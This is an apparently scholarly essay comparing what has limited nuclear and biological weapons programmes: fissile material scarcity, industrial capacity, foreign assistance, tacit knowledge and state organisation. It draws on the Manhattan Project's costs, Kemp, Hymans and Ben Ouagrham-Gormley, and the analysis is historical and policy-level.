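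The American government now wants companies to turn the surplus plutonium into reactor fuel. Nilsen (2026), in *The Trump administration is working on a deal to give weapons-grade plutonium*, reported for CNN that the government had chosen five companies for advanced negotiations. The Department of Energy (2026) presents the plan as a way to turn an expensive waste problem into a national energy asset. Three Democratic members of Congress had already objected that the plan would make it easier for hostile states or terrorists to get plutonium, and that America could hardly discourage other countries from using plutonium as fuel if it did so itself. Reactors might eventually reduce the stock, but more organisations would handle it in the meantime, which is a step in the wrong direction on Allison's view of the problem.

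Outsiders also know less about nuclear forces than they used to. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. SIPRI says that its expiry ended a source of official data on both countries' forces and that nuclear-armed states in general have become more secretive.

Iran is the most urgent case. It stopped admitting inspectors to its main nuclear sites after the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, and a second war began in February 2026. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the IAEA reported in November 2026 that it could not confirm where Iran's highly enriched uranium was, or rule out that Iran had diverted some of it from peaceful use. The agency's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, for the first time in twenty years,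 according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Bombing can set back the production of new material, but here it also led inspectors to lose track of the material Iran already had, which is a serious loss if material is the main constraint.

### Why biology is different

Nuclear inspectors do much of their work by counting. They compare the fissile material declared at a plant with what they find there, and any discrepancy needs an explanation. Counting makes sense because the amount of fissile material does not increase unless somebody runs a plant to make more.

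Living organisms reproduce, so a small stock can become a large one, and inspectors who measure a stock learn little about its future size. Most organisms that cause disease also occur in nature, so governments cannot collect and guard them all. Some biological weapons use poisons, which do not reproduce, but the organisms that make the poisons do. Allison himself contrasted nuclear terrorism with bioterrorism when he called the nuclear problem finite.

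Biological controls therefore concentrate on people, services and facilities. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks humanity was lucky that fissile material is so hard to make, suggests controls that include background checks and monitoring for staff in some laboratories, licences for amateur biologists, and limits on access to some advanced instruments. He also suggests having a few closely watched companies make DNA to order, so that customers would not need their own machines.

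Some of these measures create an artificial scarcity. If only a few companies provide a service, governments can watch them much as they watch enrichment plants. But enrichment plants are large, expensive and rare, while biological laboratories are common and nearly all of them do legitimate work in medicine, farming or research. Restrictions on them therefore fall mostly on people who mean no harm. Somebody also has to judge whom to trust, which can't be done by measuring a stock of material.

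## Industry as the main constraint

People who blame weak industry for shortages of fissile material have their best evidence in the bill for the first atomic bombs.

### What the Manhattan Project paid for

The Manhattan Project had spent almost $1.9 billion in the money of the time by the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. Its breakdown of the spending comes from the research behind Stephen Schwartz's book *Atomic Audit*.

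| Site or purpose | Cost | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mainly uranium enrichment) | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium production) | $390 million | 21% |
| Raw and special materials | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (weapon design) | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Government overhead | $37 million | 2% |
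| Heavy water plants (a reserve option for the reactors) | $27 million | 1% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the fissile material, accounted for about 84 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost. Los Alamos, where Robert Oppenheimer's physicists designed the weapon, accounted for 4 per cent, and each of the two largest plants at Oak Ridge cost more than six times as much as Los Alamos. Nearly three-quarters of the project's spending was listed in the accounts as "plant", which Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, takes to mean construction and other one-off costs. The Americans were paying mainly for a system that could keep making bombs, and only secondarily for the few they had made by the end of the war. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr reportedly said he had always thought building a bomb was impossible without "turning the whole country into a factory".

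The workforce was just as lopsided. The project employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944, of whom at most a couple of thousand were at Los Alamos. Turnover was high, so many more people took part overall. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimates about half a million by August 1945, or one American in 250. His estimate treats every hire as a different person, so it counts anyone who left and came back twice. He has seen estimates of about 600,000 people for the first Soviet bomb, which would be a similar share of the population.

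Contractors building Hanford had to replace about a fifth of their workers every month, and those building Oak Ridge about a sixth. A project can survive that turnover only if newcomers can do most of the jobs. The Manhattan Project needed some people with very rare skills, but most of its workers had ordinary skills, and only a large economy could spare so many of them during a war.

The Manhattan Project was small relative to the American economy. It cost less than 1 per cent of what the United States spent on the war, and the country spent about three times as much on tanks, according to Brookings. Wellerstein cites records found by Cameron Reed that put Oak Ridge's share of American electricity use near 0.9 per cent, far below the popular claim of a seventh. When the science administrator Vannevar Bush asked President Roosevelt to approve the full effort in December 1942, he guessed that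 it would cost $400 million. The government eventually paid about five times that.

Britain is a good test of the industrial argument because it had the ideas first, thanks to Frisch and Peierls. But it was under air attack and short of labour, and could not spare the factories. Its scientists joined the American project, and Britain did not test a bomb of its own until 1952. Wellerstein similarly argues that Germany's scientists were not hopelessly far behind, but its government never began industrial production.

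### Why the largest bill may not be the main cause

Industry accounted for 84 per cent of spending on the bomb and science for 4 per cent, but these shares don't show which mattered more, because both were necessary. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that there would have been no bomb without scientists, and that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Closing Los Alamos would have saved 4 per cent of the money and left the United States with fissile material but no bomb. Wellerstein, who stresses the cost of the plants, says in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013) that the government, the military, the contractors and the academic scientists were all necessary.

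Spending measures how much of each input a project bought and at what price. The Frisch-Peierls memorandum cost almost nothing, however much it mattered. A fairer test is how much sooner the bomb would have arrived with a little more of each input. By this test, industry mattered a great deal between 1943 and 1945, when extra physicists at Los Alamos could have done little to speed up construction in Tennessee. It mattered much less in 1940, when thinking was still the main constraint.

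The Manhattan Project's cost also reflects its hurry. The Americans paid for several ways of making fissile material at once because they didn't know which would work in time. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes how they went straight from the laboratory to full-size factories without building pilot plants, then dealt with shutdowns and constant troubleshooting. A later government with more time, and knowing that a bomb could be built, would not need to spend in the same way. The project's spending is therefore strong evidence that it took a great industrial power to build the first bomb during the war, but much weaker evidence about what Pakistan needed in the 1970s.

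### Measuring industrial capacity

To compare later states, researchers need a measure of industry that doesn't depend on whether a state built a bomb. The political scientist Stephen Meyer devised the best-known one in *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation* (1984). He listed the general capabilities that a basic weapons programme would draw on, such as mining, steel, construction, electricity, chemicals and several kinds of engineer and scientist, and looked for national statistics on each. Where there were none, he used stand-ins, such as the car and radio assembly that Sagan criticised.

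Jo and Gartzke simplified this into seven items, including uranium deposits, electricity and various specialists. A state's score is the number of items it has. This is convenient for statistical work, but it fits badly with the idea of a binding constraint. If all seven items are necessary and none can be imported, a state with six items scores higher than a state with four, even though neither can build a weapon. The sum makes more sense if states can buy or improvise what they lack, because a high score then means they have less to make up. Using the sum therefore partly assumes that states can do this, which is in dispute.

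A yes-or-no item also doesn't measure quantity, so a country with enough engineers for one small laboratory may get the same point as a country that could staff ten large ones.

Other scholars use a general index of national power from the Correlates of War project, a long-running collection of data on states and conflict. The index averages a country's share of the world's soldiers, military spending, iron and steel production, energy use, population and city-dwellers. *Why Do Less Capable States Go Nuclear?* (Ballus 2023), a master's thesis, finds a sharp divide on this index among states that built nuclear weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India have stayed in the top sixteen since acquiring them. Pakistan, South Africa, Israel and North Korea never entered the top fifteen, yet they built nuclear weapons while Japan, Germany and Italy have not.

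The divide on this index is partly between big countries and small ones, so it damages the industrial argument less than it first seems to. Three of the index's six components are counts of people, so India and China scored high while most of their citizens were very poor, and Israel scores low because it is small, however good its engineers are. Ballus also assumes that any reasonably organised and motivated state could get a bomb, so the thesis can't be used to show that industry doesn't matter.

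In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) count plants that produce fissile material rather than measuring general industry. They find that thirty-one countries had the capacity to produce it at some time between 1939 and 2012, while ten acquired weapons. Bleek's count of states that explored a weapons programme is also thirty-one, but only by coincidence. Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* lists 253 plants, with their dates and whether each had foreign help, had a military purpose or began in secret.

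This is closer to what a bomb requires, and it would not rank Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea. But governments build such plants partly because they want them, so the data mix ability with desire, as counts of weapons programmes do. Counting plants therefore shows which countries have the capacity now, but not how much industry a country needs to get it. Finding that out requires studying countries that tried, as Scott Kemp did.

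### Kemp's challenge

Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had advised the State Department, examined the history of the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium. He studied twenty-one programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to *3Questions*, an MIT News interview with him. He concluded that technology stopped being a barrier during the 1970s and 1980s. The centrifuges that countries need to enrich uranium have changed little since the 1960s, while ordinary manufacturing has improved everywhere.

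Kemp argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly all states could now build basic centrifuges without foreign help or export-controlled goods. He draws on the history of twenty countries and on declassified American and British government studies. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) quotes his finding that fourteen countries succeeded "using only a minimum of technical and human resources". In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, instead counts thirteen of twenty states that built enrichment facilities without outside help. The basic programmes that relied on their own work took about two years on average to produce a working centrifuge.

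That is far short of half a million workers. If Kemp is right, the Manhattan Project needed so much because it was first and in a hurry, and a modern state with modest industry could make the same material far more cheaply. Export controls would then stop fewer countries than their supporters believe. Kemp would still keep them, because he thinks they slow states down, keep better machines out of reach and matter for other ways of making material. But he wants governments to put more effort into addressing the reasons states want a bomb.

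His evidence is good because it comes from countries that actually developed centrifuges, rather than from a list of products such as cars and radios. But it covers only the step of building a working centrifuge. A country would still have to build a plant full of them and then a bomb, and most of the countries he studied stopped well short of a weapon. Two of his examples, Italy and Sweden, were already industrial countries. The claim that most developing countries could do the same is an extrapolation from industrial countries like these and a smaller number of poorer states.

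Kemp concedes that running a research and development programme is still hard. He names Libya and possibly Iraq as countries held back by their political and bureaucratic institutions, and thinks that controls on technology can make such weaknesses worse. This matters because the governments that other states most fear may often have such institutions, so controls could be nearly useless against Sweden and still quite useful against Libya.

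The timing is also hard to explain if industry was the main constraint, because projects should then have become quicker as industry spread. Kemp dates the disappearance of the technical barrier to the 1970s and 1980s, but Hymans's record shows that weapons projects started going badly at about the same time. Part of the explanation is that weaker states were now the ones trying. But among the projects in Hymans's list since 1970, the states with more industry weren't consistently more successful. South Korea, Brazil and Yugoslavia had more industry than Pakistan, but only Pakistan got a weapon. American pressure helped to end South Korea's project, so its failure may have had more to do with politics than with industry.

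### Pakistan, North Korea and foreign help

Pakistan began its nuclear weapons project in 1972, after losing the eastern half of the country in a war with India. Its leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, had said years earlier that Pakistanis would eat grass if they had to in order to get a bomb. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and had probably been able to assemble one about a decade earlier. North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, only a few years after a famine that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people.

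Pakistan and North Korea show that a country can build a bomb while very poor and without a generally advanced economy. They are weaker evidence that it can do so without industry, since both had some industrial base. A government can concentrate its best engineers, electricity and foreign currency on one project and neglect almost everything else, and average income is a poor guide to how much it can concentrate. Pakistan has a large population, so even a small educated minority amounts to many people. North Korea was poor by the 1990s, but it had inherited and expanded a substantial heavy industry, and for some time after the Korean War it was more industrialised than the South.

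Another possibility is that they got the industry they lacked from other countries. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argued that countries which receive the most sensitive nuclear technology from other states are more likely to acquire weapons. He counted at least fourteen such transfers between 1958 and 2002, according to Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*. They include French help to Israel and Chinese help to Pakistan, which both got the bomb, and Pakistani help to Libya, which did not.

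Montgomery doubts that such help speeds projects up much, and he cites Pakistan as an example. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge plans from the European enrichment company Urenco in the 1970s. Kemp estimates that Pakistan still took six years to complete its machine, compared with an average of two for the basic home-grown programmes. Pakistan lacked the experience of the people who had drawn the plans, and it had to buy abroad much of what its own companies could not make. Khan's network later sold equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Khan said that the Iranians and Libyans lacked "the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how".

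I would not read too much into the difference between six years and two. Pakistan was trying to build a more complex machine than the basic programmes were, and nobody knows how long it would have taken without help. The comparison also has a selection problem, which Montgomery acknowledges. Countries that look for help tend to be the ones least able to use it, so we would expect them to do badly even if the help were useful.

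Khan's help also had a drawback that is easier to document. His network's customers bought similar goods, which made them easier to trace, and by 2000 American and British intelligence knew that he was supplying Libya. In 2003 they had a ship carrying parts to Libya stopped, and Libya gave up its programme that year. North Korea benefited more from the network, but only later. Its first test used plutonium, which it had made by other means, so Khan's centrifuges did not make that test happen sooner.

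These cases favour a modest version of the industrial argument. Foreign help can supply what a country's own factories can't make, but it isn't much use unless the country already has some industry and skill. Israel had enough of both, and Libya didn't. Khan's remark about his customers supports the same view, although he had his own reasons for blaming them.

Matthew Fuhrmann, who built the plant data with Tkach, has argued that countries which receive reactors, fuel and training for peaceful purposes become more likely to start weapons programmes, because the same engineers and equipment are useful for both. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* takes the opposite view. It accepts that a power programme adds to a country's technical ability, but argues that it also brings in foreign suppliers and inspectors who may notice a secret project, and gives the country more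 to lose from sanctions. Both effects are plausible, but they are hard to measure separately. Sagan says in his review of the field, *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, that researchers still lack robust knowledge of how civilian nuclear power relates to the acquisition of weapons.

### Does biology need industry?

Biological weapons have never required industrial plants on the scale of Oak Ridge. The American wartime programme employed about 4,000 people at its peak, roughly a thirtieth of the Manhattan Project's peak, and Japan's Unit 731 had perhaps 3,000. The Soviet programme, by far the largest, employed tens of thousands, in peacetime and over decades. Any country with a drug or vaccine industry already has much of the general equipment and many of the trained people that a state programme would use, so a lack of factories has probably stopped few governments from acquiring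 biological weapons.

The sponsors hired enough people to build arsenals for armies, research many diseases at once and keep large stocks in reserve, so these numbers don't show how small a programme could be. Allison's point that nuclear terrorists need much less than a state does also applies to biological terrorists, who don't face the obstacle of obtaining fissile material.

The falling price of DNA sequencing doesn't show that cheaper biotechnology has removed the need for industry, although people who think it has often point to prices. The best-known figures, from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, show the cost of sequencing a human genome falling from nearly $100 million in 2001 to well under $1,000 two decades later. But the American and Japanese wartime programmes ran before anybody knew the structure of DNA, so cheap sequencing can't have removed any of their costs.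 It may make new weapons possible, as Joy feared, but the fall in price doesn't establish that.

Cheaper equipment matters more to a small group than to a state, since a state could always afford the old equipment. It would remove the main obstacle only if that obstacle had been money and industrial facilities. The large programmes give some reason to doubt this, because they had plenty of both and most still disappointed the governments that paid for them.

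## Organisation and practical skill as the main constraint

Some scholars argue that the large biological weapons programmes had disappointing results because knowledge spread poorly within them. A programme can have every relevant publication and excellent scientists but lack practised skill, or have that skill in one building and fail to pass it on to the next. These scholars make a similar argument about nuclear weapons programmes, where rulers have often undermined the work of scientists they needed.

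### Tacit knowledge and how people lose it

The chemist Michael Polanyi developed the idea of tacit knowledge in the mid-twentieth century, summarising it as "We can know more than we can tell." Dennis explains in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, that Polanyi also had a political purpose. He feared that governments would take over the planning of science. If a scientist's knowledge was too personal for the state to possess, officials could hardly direct research well.

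Some practical skills are hard to put into words. Most cyclists can't say how they balance, and nobody teaches a child to ride with a list of instructions. Laboratory work is partly like this. In the 1930s, Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, but other laboratories often could not build their own without hiring one of Lawrence's students. Even Merle Tuve, among the best experimental physicists of the decade, brought in a Berkeley graduate.

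Nuclear weapons designers also learn from practice and from one another. Dennis reports that American laboratories take about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about fifty people with that level of judgement. He also cites the Livermore laboratory, founded in 1952, whose first two weapons tests failed even though its designers could read all of Los Alamos's secret writings. One explosion was too weak to bring down the test tower. But Livermore's designers were deliberately trying something different from Los Alamos, so their failures don't show how hard it would have been to copy an existing bomb.

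People lose tacit knowledge when they stop practising, and organisations lose it when people leave. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of expert reviews of a book on biological weapons, mentions a nuclear example. In the early 2000s the American government wanted to make more of a material used in Trident missile warheads, but specialists had retired after the Cold War, and the work ran into delays and rising costs.

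Equipment can also reduce the need for skill. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine and train people to use it. A claim that a task needs tacit knowledge may therefore be out of date a decade later.

### Could people uninvent nuclear weapons?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that nuclear weapons could be uninvented in what they called an important but qualified sense. If the world stopped making them and designers retired without training successors, some of the practical skill might be lost. Nuclear physics would stay in the textbooks, but a government that later wanted a bomb would have to repeat some of the original invention instead of simply copying it. The two sociologists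 were answering people who thought permanent disarmament was impossible because the bomb could not be uninvented.

The argument draws on history and on interviews with weapons designers. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of it, recalls that Wigner advised Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The bomb turned out to need much more engineering than the physicists had expected. The Soviet Union then tried to copy it using a detailed description from Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist, but took four years, slightly longer than the original had taken. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though it was copying the same bomb and could call on scientists who had worked on it.

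The total time Britain and the Soviet Union took doesn't show how much of the delay came from missing skill. Both had to produce fissile material as well as design a weapon, and Wellerstein thinks raw materials were the main limit on the Soviet bomb. In the interviews, American designers insisted that computer programs could not replace their judgement. They may well be right, but their laboratories also depended on the government believing it. Spinardi (1998) himself accepted in *Nuclear Weapons Experts* that people can always dispute how much such knowledge matters, and that they tend to take sides according to their interests.

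The Manhattan Project also complicates the argument that tacit knowledge limits weapons development because, as Dennis points out, its designers had no tacit knowledge of nuclear weapons when they began. They had practical skill in related fields, and many had learned electronics by building amateur radios. Los Alamos opened in 1943 and tested a bomb in July 1945. If the design were forgotten and a later team needed about as long to reinvent it, the delay would be two or three years. The later team would know from the start that a bomb was possible and would have far better computers, but it might not have staff as talented.

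Dennis therefore calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show-stopper. He expects a programme without it to fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. If news reports are right, China gave Pakistan a weapon design in 1982, but the design apparently did little to speed Pakistan up because its engineers still had to learn how to build the weapon. Dennis values the delay mainly because it gives other governments time for diplomacy.

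MacKenzie and Spinardi claimed little more than this. They said that nothing in their research ruled out somebody making a crude device reasonably quickly, and that the obstacles to lasting disarmament are ultimately political. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats skill as one of several things a state would have to undo, along with its materials, its institutions and the meaning people attach to the weapons. His version is easier to defend, since a state that kept its plutonium and its factories could retrain designers. There isn't much research on how weapons skills are lost. Gusterson (2005), in *A Pedagogy of Diminishing Returns*, observes that scholars of science have written much more about how fields grow than about how they decline.

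### How knowledge spreads inside a biological programme

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley applied the idea of tacit knowledge to biological weapons in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012) and published a book with the same main title in 2014. She teaches biodefence at George Mason University and interviewed people who had worked in the Soviet and American programmes. Most of them had first-hand experience that no current American official has.

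In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says analysts misjudged biological weapons because they borrowed their method from the study of nuclear weapons. Nuclear analysts look for scarce materials and special equipment. Biological weapons require organisms and equipment that also have ordinary civilian uses, so analysts who look only for scarce goods find few obstacles and conclude that the weapons are easy to make. She thinks the obstacle is the skill needed to use the organisms and equipment.

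Ben Ouagrham-Gormley bases her argument on how little of a scientist's skill gets into print. Scientists could explain some of what is left out, but only to a colleague who is there to notice it. The rest is too habitual or complicated to put into words, and newcomers learn it through long collaboration. One research group spent ten years preparing a controversial influenza experiment and four more carrying it out, then reported it in an eight-page article. She doubts that an untrained reader could repeat such work from the article.

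She also argues that civilian skill doesn't carry over easily to weapons. In the 1970s the Soviet government staffed a new institute called Vector with leading scientists from a nearby university. They took about five years to learn the work, even with experienced people from another site to teach them. American veterans told her they had needed about two decades, starting from nothing. These figures are recollections, and the American one depends on when people felt they knew enough. But both groups had money and talent that a beginner would lack.

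No individual has all the skill that a programme needs. A team knows things jointly that none of its members knows alone, much as Muthukrishna and Henrich describe for whole societies. What a programme achieves therefore depends on how often its people meet and how well they work together. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley names four things that decide this:

- how managers divide up the work
- whether they run the programme by trust or by fear
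- how the organisation connects its sites and departments
- whether colleagues share enough background to understand one another

A programme's success also depends on how much priority political leaders give it, the state of the economy, and whether its staff can make use of any foreign help they receive.

Secrecy hinders nearly all of this. Managers of a hidden programme limit who may talk to whom, keep sites apart and hire people they trust over people who know the subject. Outside scientists can't point out mistakes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley therefore gives the Biological Weapons Convention more credit than most analysts do. The treaty has no inspectors, but it drove the remaining programmes into hiding, which made their science worse. Most people count the move into hiding as a drawback because hidden programmes are harder to find, and both effects could be real.

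Kathleen Vogel, a close collaborator of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, makes a related case in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013). According to Eden and colleagues, Vogel argues that analysts see biological threats through a "technological frame", which emphasises equipment and techniques and leaves out the social setting in which people use them. Vogel examines how outsiders misjudge a programme, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley tries to explain why a programme does well or badly. In 2015 the American delegation to a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention submitted a paper on tacit knowledge that cited both of them.

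Even experts can easily misjudge how hard it is to make a biological weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recounts asking a former Soviet weapons scientist, soon after the anthrax letters of 2001, whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon. He said it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the whole process, and at each stage he thought of something else they would have to know. By the end he had changed his mind, and veterans of the American weapons programme did the same when she asked them. Her questions may have influenced them, but their first answers had left out skills they no longer noticed.

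### Five biological programmes

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book compares five programmes. The durations and costs are her estimates.

| Programme | Duration | Spending | Main organisational failings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet Union | about 60 years | $35 billion | Rigid planning, political interference, isolated sites |
| United States | 27 years | $700 million | No unified management, constant reorganisation, low priority |
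| Iraq | about 20 years | over $80 million in the last five years | Loyalty valued above competence, violence, interruptions |
| South Africa | 12 years | over $30 million | A director with almost no oversight |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years | about $10 million | Members valued for devotion, secrecy, a disruptive move |

The Soviet programme had the most money and people, and it produced weapons. But central planners dictated its work, Communist Party and KGB officials sat in every facility, and its sites were far apart. Staff learned to follow approved procedures and sometimes faked results. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that by the 1960s the programme had achieved about as much as the American one, despite starting twenty years earlier. It then expanded enormously in secret for two decades, but its main new line of research never led to a weapon. Some directors protected good work inside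 their own institutes, but the divisions between institutes kept others from learning from it.

American scientists had far more freedom and still frustrated the military. Their biological weapons programme went through repeated reorganisations, the armed services competed over it, and projects stopped and started as the budget changed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks it badly needed someone like General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project and kept politicians, soldiers and scientists behind it, even though it too had to compete for money and materials. Without such a leader, the biological programme built weapons that the military didn't find useful.

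Iraq's programme started with a reasonable scientific base and a staff of about a hundred. The regime then pushed out many of the professionals because it wanted firm supporters of the ruling Ba'ath Party. Fear, secrecy and repeated interruptions damaged the programme further.

In South Africa, by contrast, politicians and generals left the scientists alone. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says the director, Wouter Basson, used this freedom for personal gain instead of advancing the programme. A South African court acquitted him of fraud and other charges in 2002.

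Aum Shinrikyo had money and educated members, but it had no state support and had to hide from the police. It lost some of the skill its members had built up when it moved its work from Tokyo to a site near Mount Fuji. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to wonder whether American talk about biological weapons being easy to make was a trick to waste terrorists' time.

The table also shows a weakness in the theory. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames too much control in the Soviet Union, too little in South Africa and too little coordination in America. Each diagnosis is believable, but a theory that can explain failure by too much control or by too little will fit almost any disappointing programme. She answers that her factors work in combination, so no single one should be expected to predict the outcome. Montgomery, a reviewer in the discussion that Eden and colleagues published, wanted a table rating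 every programme on every factor, so that readers could look for the combinations that matter. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that such a table might oversimplify. It might, but without something like it the theory is hard to test on a sixth programme.

### Nuclear scientists and their rulers

Hymans has a narrower explanation for the poor record of nuclear projects begun since 1970, of which only South Africa's succeeded fairly quickly. He blames rulers who don't let scientists behave as professionals. *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013) is a debate over his book that sets out the argument and some good objections, with a reply from him.

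According to Hymans, scientists on a nuclear project need ample resources, control over their own working methods and an emotional commitment to the goal, which usually comes from national pride. Whether they get these depends largely on the kind of state they work in. Borrowing from the sociologist Max Weber, he places states on a scale from "legal-rational", where rules and professional institutions limit what a leader can do, to "neo-patrimonial", where the leader hands out offices and favours as he likes. Neo-patrimonial leaders can interfere with the scientists' work at will, so a leader who badly wants the bomb may harm his own project.

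Iraq is Hymans's main example of failure. Saddam Hussein's scientists always had reason to fear him, and Hymans thinks conditions became unbearable after 1987, when Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel took over the programme. But Gaurav Kampani, another participant in the debate, notes that the scientists made little progress between 1981 and 1987, even though Saddam largely left them alone. Kampani puts more blame on the chief scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, who ran the work in an authoritarian way and stopped groups from sharing information, and adds that Iraq was short of trained people and industry.

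Hymans chose to study China because it is a harder case for his argument. Mao Zedong interfered at least as much as Saddam, yet China tested a nuclear weapon in 1964. Hymans argues that General Nie Rongzhen, who managed the programme, cleverly protected his scientists from politics. He also describes a struggle between Mao's followers and officials around President Liu Shaoqi, who wanted a state that ran by rules. The bomb project did well when Liu's side was stronger and suffered when Mao's was. Kampani replies that China's submarine-launched missile took nearly two decades, much of that time after Mao's death, which is hard to explain if Mao was the main problem.

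The two countries differed in more than management. China had received Soviet technical help and had a far larger population to draw engineers from. But the comparison does show that a dictatorship can build a bomb if somebody shields the scientists, so the type of state alone doesn't determine whether a program succeeds. Hymans agrees, saying that institutions create strong tendencies that exceptional people can overcome.

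Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer compared Iraq with Libya in *Unclear Physics* (2016). As Eden and colleagues summarise her argument, Saddam and Muammar Gaddafi made such demands that their scientists and officials, out of fear, promised unrealistic progress, and the two programmes then failed in different ways. She thinks Iraq came close to a weapon and Libya never did. Gaddafi had weakened the Libyan state so much that it had few institutions able to run such a project. Similarly, Dennis can't see who in Libya could have used the equipment it bought from Khan's network, and notes that Gaddafi also bought advanced conventional weapons that nobody in his armed forces could operate.

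Her work focuses less on rulers' meddling than on their ignorance. Saddam could frighten his scientists, but he could not tell whether they were right. Kampani argues that rulers in general lack the expertise to judge what their scientists tell them. Other experts can check the claims in an open programme, but a secret programme has few such experts. Around 1950, for example, the émigré physicist Ronald Richter persuaded Argentina's president, Juan Perón, that he had mastered nuclear fusion when he had not.

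When President Tito ordered work on a bomb in 1974, many of the scientists Yugoslavia needed had already moved to the West. Hymans says that Atoms for Peace, the American-led policy of sharing civilian nuclear technology, had helped them make the contacts and build the careers that took them there. He suspects that the same thing happened in many other badly run states. Fuhrmann objects that it is hard to think of a second example, and that India gained from civilian nuclear help. Hymans answers that India had unusually strong institutions for a poor country. This answer is consistent with his theory but doesn't provide a second example.

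### How well the explanation holds up

The decline in success since 1970 is probably not a fluke. Leaving out Iran, six of the sixteen projects on Hymans's list failed, and all six were among the nine later projects. If the starting date made no difference, the chance of this would be about one in ninety-five. But this doesn't explain why the later projects did worse. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, richer states mostly stopped trying, and foreign governments became more determined to interfere.

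Foreign interference is a serious rival explanation. Iraq's programme ended with the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed. Israeli aircraft destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007. The United States pressed South Korea to stop, and Libya gave up its programme after Western governments intercepted a shipment. Foreign governments helped to end at least four of the six failed programmes. Hymans could reply that a well-run project would have finished before anybody stopped it. That is convincing for Libya, whose programme lasted thirty-three years, but less so for South Korea. The two explanations also overlap, because sanctions and the threat of attack push programmes into secrecy, which makes them harder to manage.

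Some projects fit the theory badly. Fuhrmann points out that the Soviet Union under Stalin ran the second most efficient nuclear weapons project in history, and that the United States, which ran the fastest, scores below Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on the index Hymans used for institutional quality. Hymans calls that index very crude and puts little weight on it. He says Soviet leaders respected the autonomy of their nuclear scientists. If so, the Soviet case supports his claim about how scientists should be treated but weakens his claim that the type of state determines how they are treated. The reasoning may also be circular, since historians may be more likely to find respect for scientists in projects they know succeeded.

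Fuhrmann also thinks Hymans dismissed the leaders' determination too quickly. The Americans built their bomb during a world war, while Brazil's need for one faded as its relations with its neighbours improved. Hymans replies that he studied only states that had already committed to a bomb, which partly answers the objection. But commitment still varies a lot among those states, and why rulers want the weapon is a separate question.

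The biological cases raise a more basic problem, because people don't agree about what counts as success. Hymans, reviewing Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book in the discussion by Eden and colleagues, complains that she never clearly defines it. An army wants a weapon that works predictably and spares its own troops, but someone who only wants to kill many people may be satisfied with less. Hymans cites the 1979 accident in Sverdlovsk, where anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility and killed dozens of people. He says it might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been different, even though the programme was still struggling to make a proper battlefield weapon.

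She replied that Sverdlovsk was an accident and that the anthrax was still under development. She counts a weapon as working if it can cause mass casualties when delivered. By that standard the Soviet Union and the United States succeeded, regardless of what their generals thought, and Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo did not. Her definition makes the comparison clearer, but it doesn't fully answer Hymans, who was asking how much reassurance people should take from programmes that disappointed their armies. The Soviet example offers little reassurance.

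Whether a programme counts as a success can depend on the standard used to judge it. Kampani cites Iraq's biological programme as a success and uses it against Hymans, asking why Saddam's methods ruined only the nuclear work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts it as a failure. Similarly, Hymans notes that South Africa's programme did what its sponsors mainly wanted by supplying death squads with means of assassination. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley may be right that the South African programme could never have made anything larger, but nobody had asked it to do so.

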